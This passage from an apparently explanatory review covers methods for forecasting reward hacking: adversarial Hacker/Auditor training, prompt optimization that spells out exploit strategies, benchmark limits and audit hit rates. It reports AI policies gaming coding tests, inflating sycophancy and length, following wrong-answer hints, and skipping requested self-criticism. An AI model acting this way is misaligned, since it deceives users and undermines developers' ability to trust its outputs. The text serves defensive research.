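A more thorough approach is to train a policy to find exploits. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, call this policy the Hacker and train it with PPO against a frozen reward model. A second network, the Auditor, learns to distinguish the Hacker's exploits from good answers using the reward model's internal activations. The Hacker loses reward when the Auditor detects an exploit, which pushes it towards exploits that the Auditor has not yet learned to recognize. This requires a separate training run, but users never interact with the resulting policy.

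One of their comparisons can be read as a test of the forecast. They retrained the reward model on the Hacker's outputs, then trained an ordinary policy against it. If the Hacker had found exploits that ordinary training never reaches, the retraining would have made little difference. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were as follows.

| | Before PPO | After PPO, original reward model | After PPO, retrained reward model |
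|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% |
| Tokens per response | 142 | 341 | 184 |
| Gaming of coding tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% |

Retraining undid about three quarters of the rise in sycophancy and length and nearly half of the rise in gaming. The Hacker had therefore learned much of what an ordinary policy would later exploit. But the researchers had chosen these three behaviours in advance, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone inspecting the Hacker's outputs would have spotted a fourth behaviour. There may well be others, since a Hacker trained only to game coding tests also became 22.5% more sycophantic, though its reward did nothing to encourage sycophancy.

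With either method, somebody still has to read the outputs and notice a pattern to identify the exploit. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, avoid much of this work by optimizing a model's instructions instead of its weights. One language model performs the task. A stronger one reads its responses and rewards, then rewrites the instructions to earn a higher reward. After many rounds, the instructions describe in ordinary language how to get a high reward.

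They tried this in three settings with known flaws. In one, half of the multiple-choice questions included a hint towards a wrong answer, and the model was rewarded for following it. In another, the reward favoured agreeing with delusional ideas, but only for users whose history showed that they trusted AI uncritically. In the third, a grader checked chains of linked words, and the model could earn more by leaving out the self-criticism the user had requested. Instructions that produced frequent hacking usually described the strategy plainly. Policies trained with reinforcement learning to exploit the same flaws revealed the strategy less consistently in their written reasoning. Reinforcement learning also needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many responses from the task model.

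This has several weaknesses as a forecast. In two of the three settings, no set of instructions earned as much reward as reinforcement learning, so training may find strategies that the rehearsal doesn't. The stronger models seemed reluctant to suggest cheating until the researchers explicitly asked for it. The optimized instructions may also omit a fault that the model already has. In an early version of the word task, the model rarely criticized itself whatever its instructions were, so it needed no instruction to avoid self-criticism.

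Best-of-n sampling fills that last gap because it selects from what the policy already writes. Instructions cover rarer behaviour because they can get a model to do something it would otherwise never do, but for the same reason they can produce false alarms. A model told to answer every question with a lone bracket would comply and collect the reward, although Lyu and colleagues' ordinary policy never found that exploit. A developer could reasonably run both rehearsals and take the exploits that appear in both most seriously.

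### What a benchmark score predicts

Most developers who choose a reward model look first at its score on a public benchmark. The original RewardBench was a poor guide to surface cues because it contained some. Its mathematics answers could be ranked by their LaTeX box. *HelpSteer3-Preference* also points out that GPT-4 decided which response was better for some of the harder chat prompts, which favoured reward models trained on GPT-4's judgements. The best models had also passed 95%, so the benchmark could barely distinguish between them.

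RewardBench 2 is harder than the first version, and leading models score at least 20 points lower on it. A reward model must pick one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Scores on the benchmark predict best-of-n results well, but PPO results much less well. In the PPO experiments, the starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests of ability, and a policy trained directly on the same preference data reached 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 brought the policy to about that level, provided they suited the policy and the training prompts. Malik and colleagues found the same contrast between best-of-n and PPO for other benchmarks.

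These results are even weaker evidence about exploits than they seem. Malik and colleagues report the best intermediate checkpoint of each PPO run, which is sensible for comparing reward models but hides any later decline. Their tests also measure abilities such as mathematics and coding, so a policy could double the length of its answers or start flattering users without scoring lower on most of them.

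A high benchmark score does not guarantee that a reward model will prefer accurate answers. Skywork-V2-8B led the benchmark with 84.1 overall and scored 84.6 on the part that tests factual accuracy, yet it strongly preferred invented details when Wang and colleagues asked about events that had never happened. The new benchmark also contains surface cues. In the part that tests whether answers stay on topic, *UNMASK* found that nine of the ten strongest cues were features such as length and formatting, and all of these were associated with the rejected responses. In the part that tests precise instructions, none of 95 candidate cues passed its statistical checks.

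### Hits, misses and false alarms

Judging an audit as a forecast requires two rates. The hit rate is the share of flagged cues that the policy later exploits. Coverage is the share of exploited cues that the audit had flagged. If an audit flags 20 cues and the policy exploits three of them, the hit rate is 15%. If the policy also exploits one cue the audit missed, coverage is 75%.

Nobody has measured either rate for an audit from start to finish. Several experiments have measured single links in the chain.

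| Link in the forecast | How often it held |
|---|---|
| A cue in the data is one the classifier relies on (*UNMASK*) | Inference: 9 of 10 for BERT, 6 of 10 for RoBERTa. Film reviews: 0 of 13 |
| A bias found by search holds on new prompts (Wang and colleagues) | 10 of 17 |
| A policy exploits a planted bonus (Wang, Hao and colleagues) | 6 of 8 |
| The top-ranked planted pattern is exploited first (Lyu and colleagues) | 12 of 12 ranked by exposure, 6 of 12 ranked by the judge's error rate |
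| An exploit was on a list written before training | Not measured |

*UNMASK* produced the figures in the first row by editing each cue out of a text without changing the correct label, then checking whether the classifier became less confident in the label associated with the cue. Pairing "always" or "every" with "never" or "no" raised the odds of contradiction tenfold in the data, but neither BERT nor RoBERTa depended on it. For film reviews, the flagged words were ordinary sentiment words, and removing one made no difference, probably because the rest of the review expressed the same opinion. Ranking cues by their strength in the data would have put several of these false alarms near the top.

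Multiplying the rows would not give a reliable overall hit rate, because they come from different models and tasks, and the two rows about policies concern features that researchers deliberately planted or rewarded. Features that a real audit flags may be much harder for a policy to reach, as triple spaces and statements of gender probably are. But a developer can discard many unreachable cues by checking how often the starting policy writes them, which would raise the hit rate but miss some rare exploits.

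The hit rate also depends on what counts as exploitation. Since the odds formula has no threshold, nearly every rewarded cue would count as a hit given enough samples. A study would have to set a threshold beforehand, such as requiring that the feature's frequency double and that the answers be judged not to have improved.

Coverage is harder to measure because it requires a complete list of exploits, and people miss exploits even in finished models. OpenAI needed several months and two investigations to explain the goblins in a widely used product, and the raccoons and pigeons were discovered only after that. A researcher who checked a trained policy only for the cues on the audit's list would find full coverage even if the policy also exploited other cues.

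In a proper trial, the auditors would submit a ranked list of cues before training, including some decoys that the reward model does not favour. The researcher would then train several policies with different random seeds. People who had not seen the list would compare each policy's answers with the starting policy's and describe what had changed, with help from an automatic count of words and phrases that had become more common. Others would match those descriptions to the list. Testing several reward models would matter more than testing many prompts, because when Pang and colleagues retrained the classifier on the same data, their policies exploited different words.

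A missed exploit can do more harm than a false alarm, because it can spread into the next model's training data before anyone notices it. To handle a false alarm, a developer only has to check the starting policy's samples and perhaps add a few counters that track the cue during training. An audit with a hit rate of 15% could therefore still be worth running, as long as the list is short enough for somebody to watch every cue on it.
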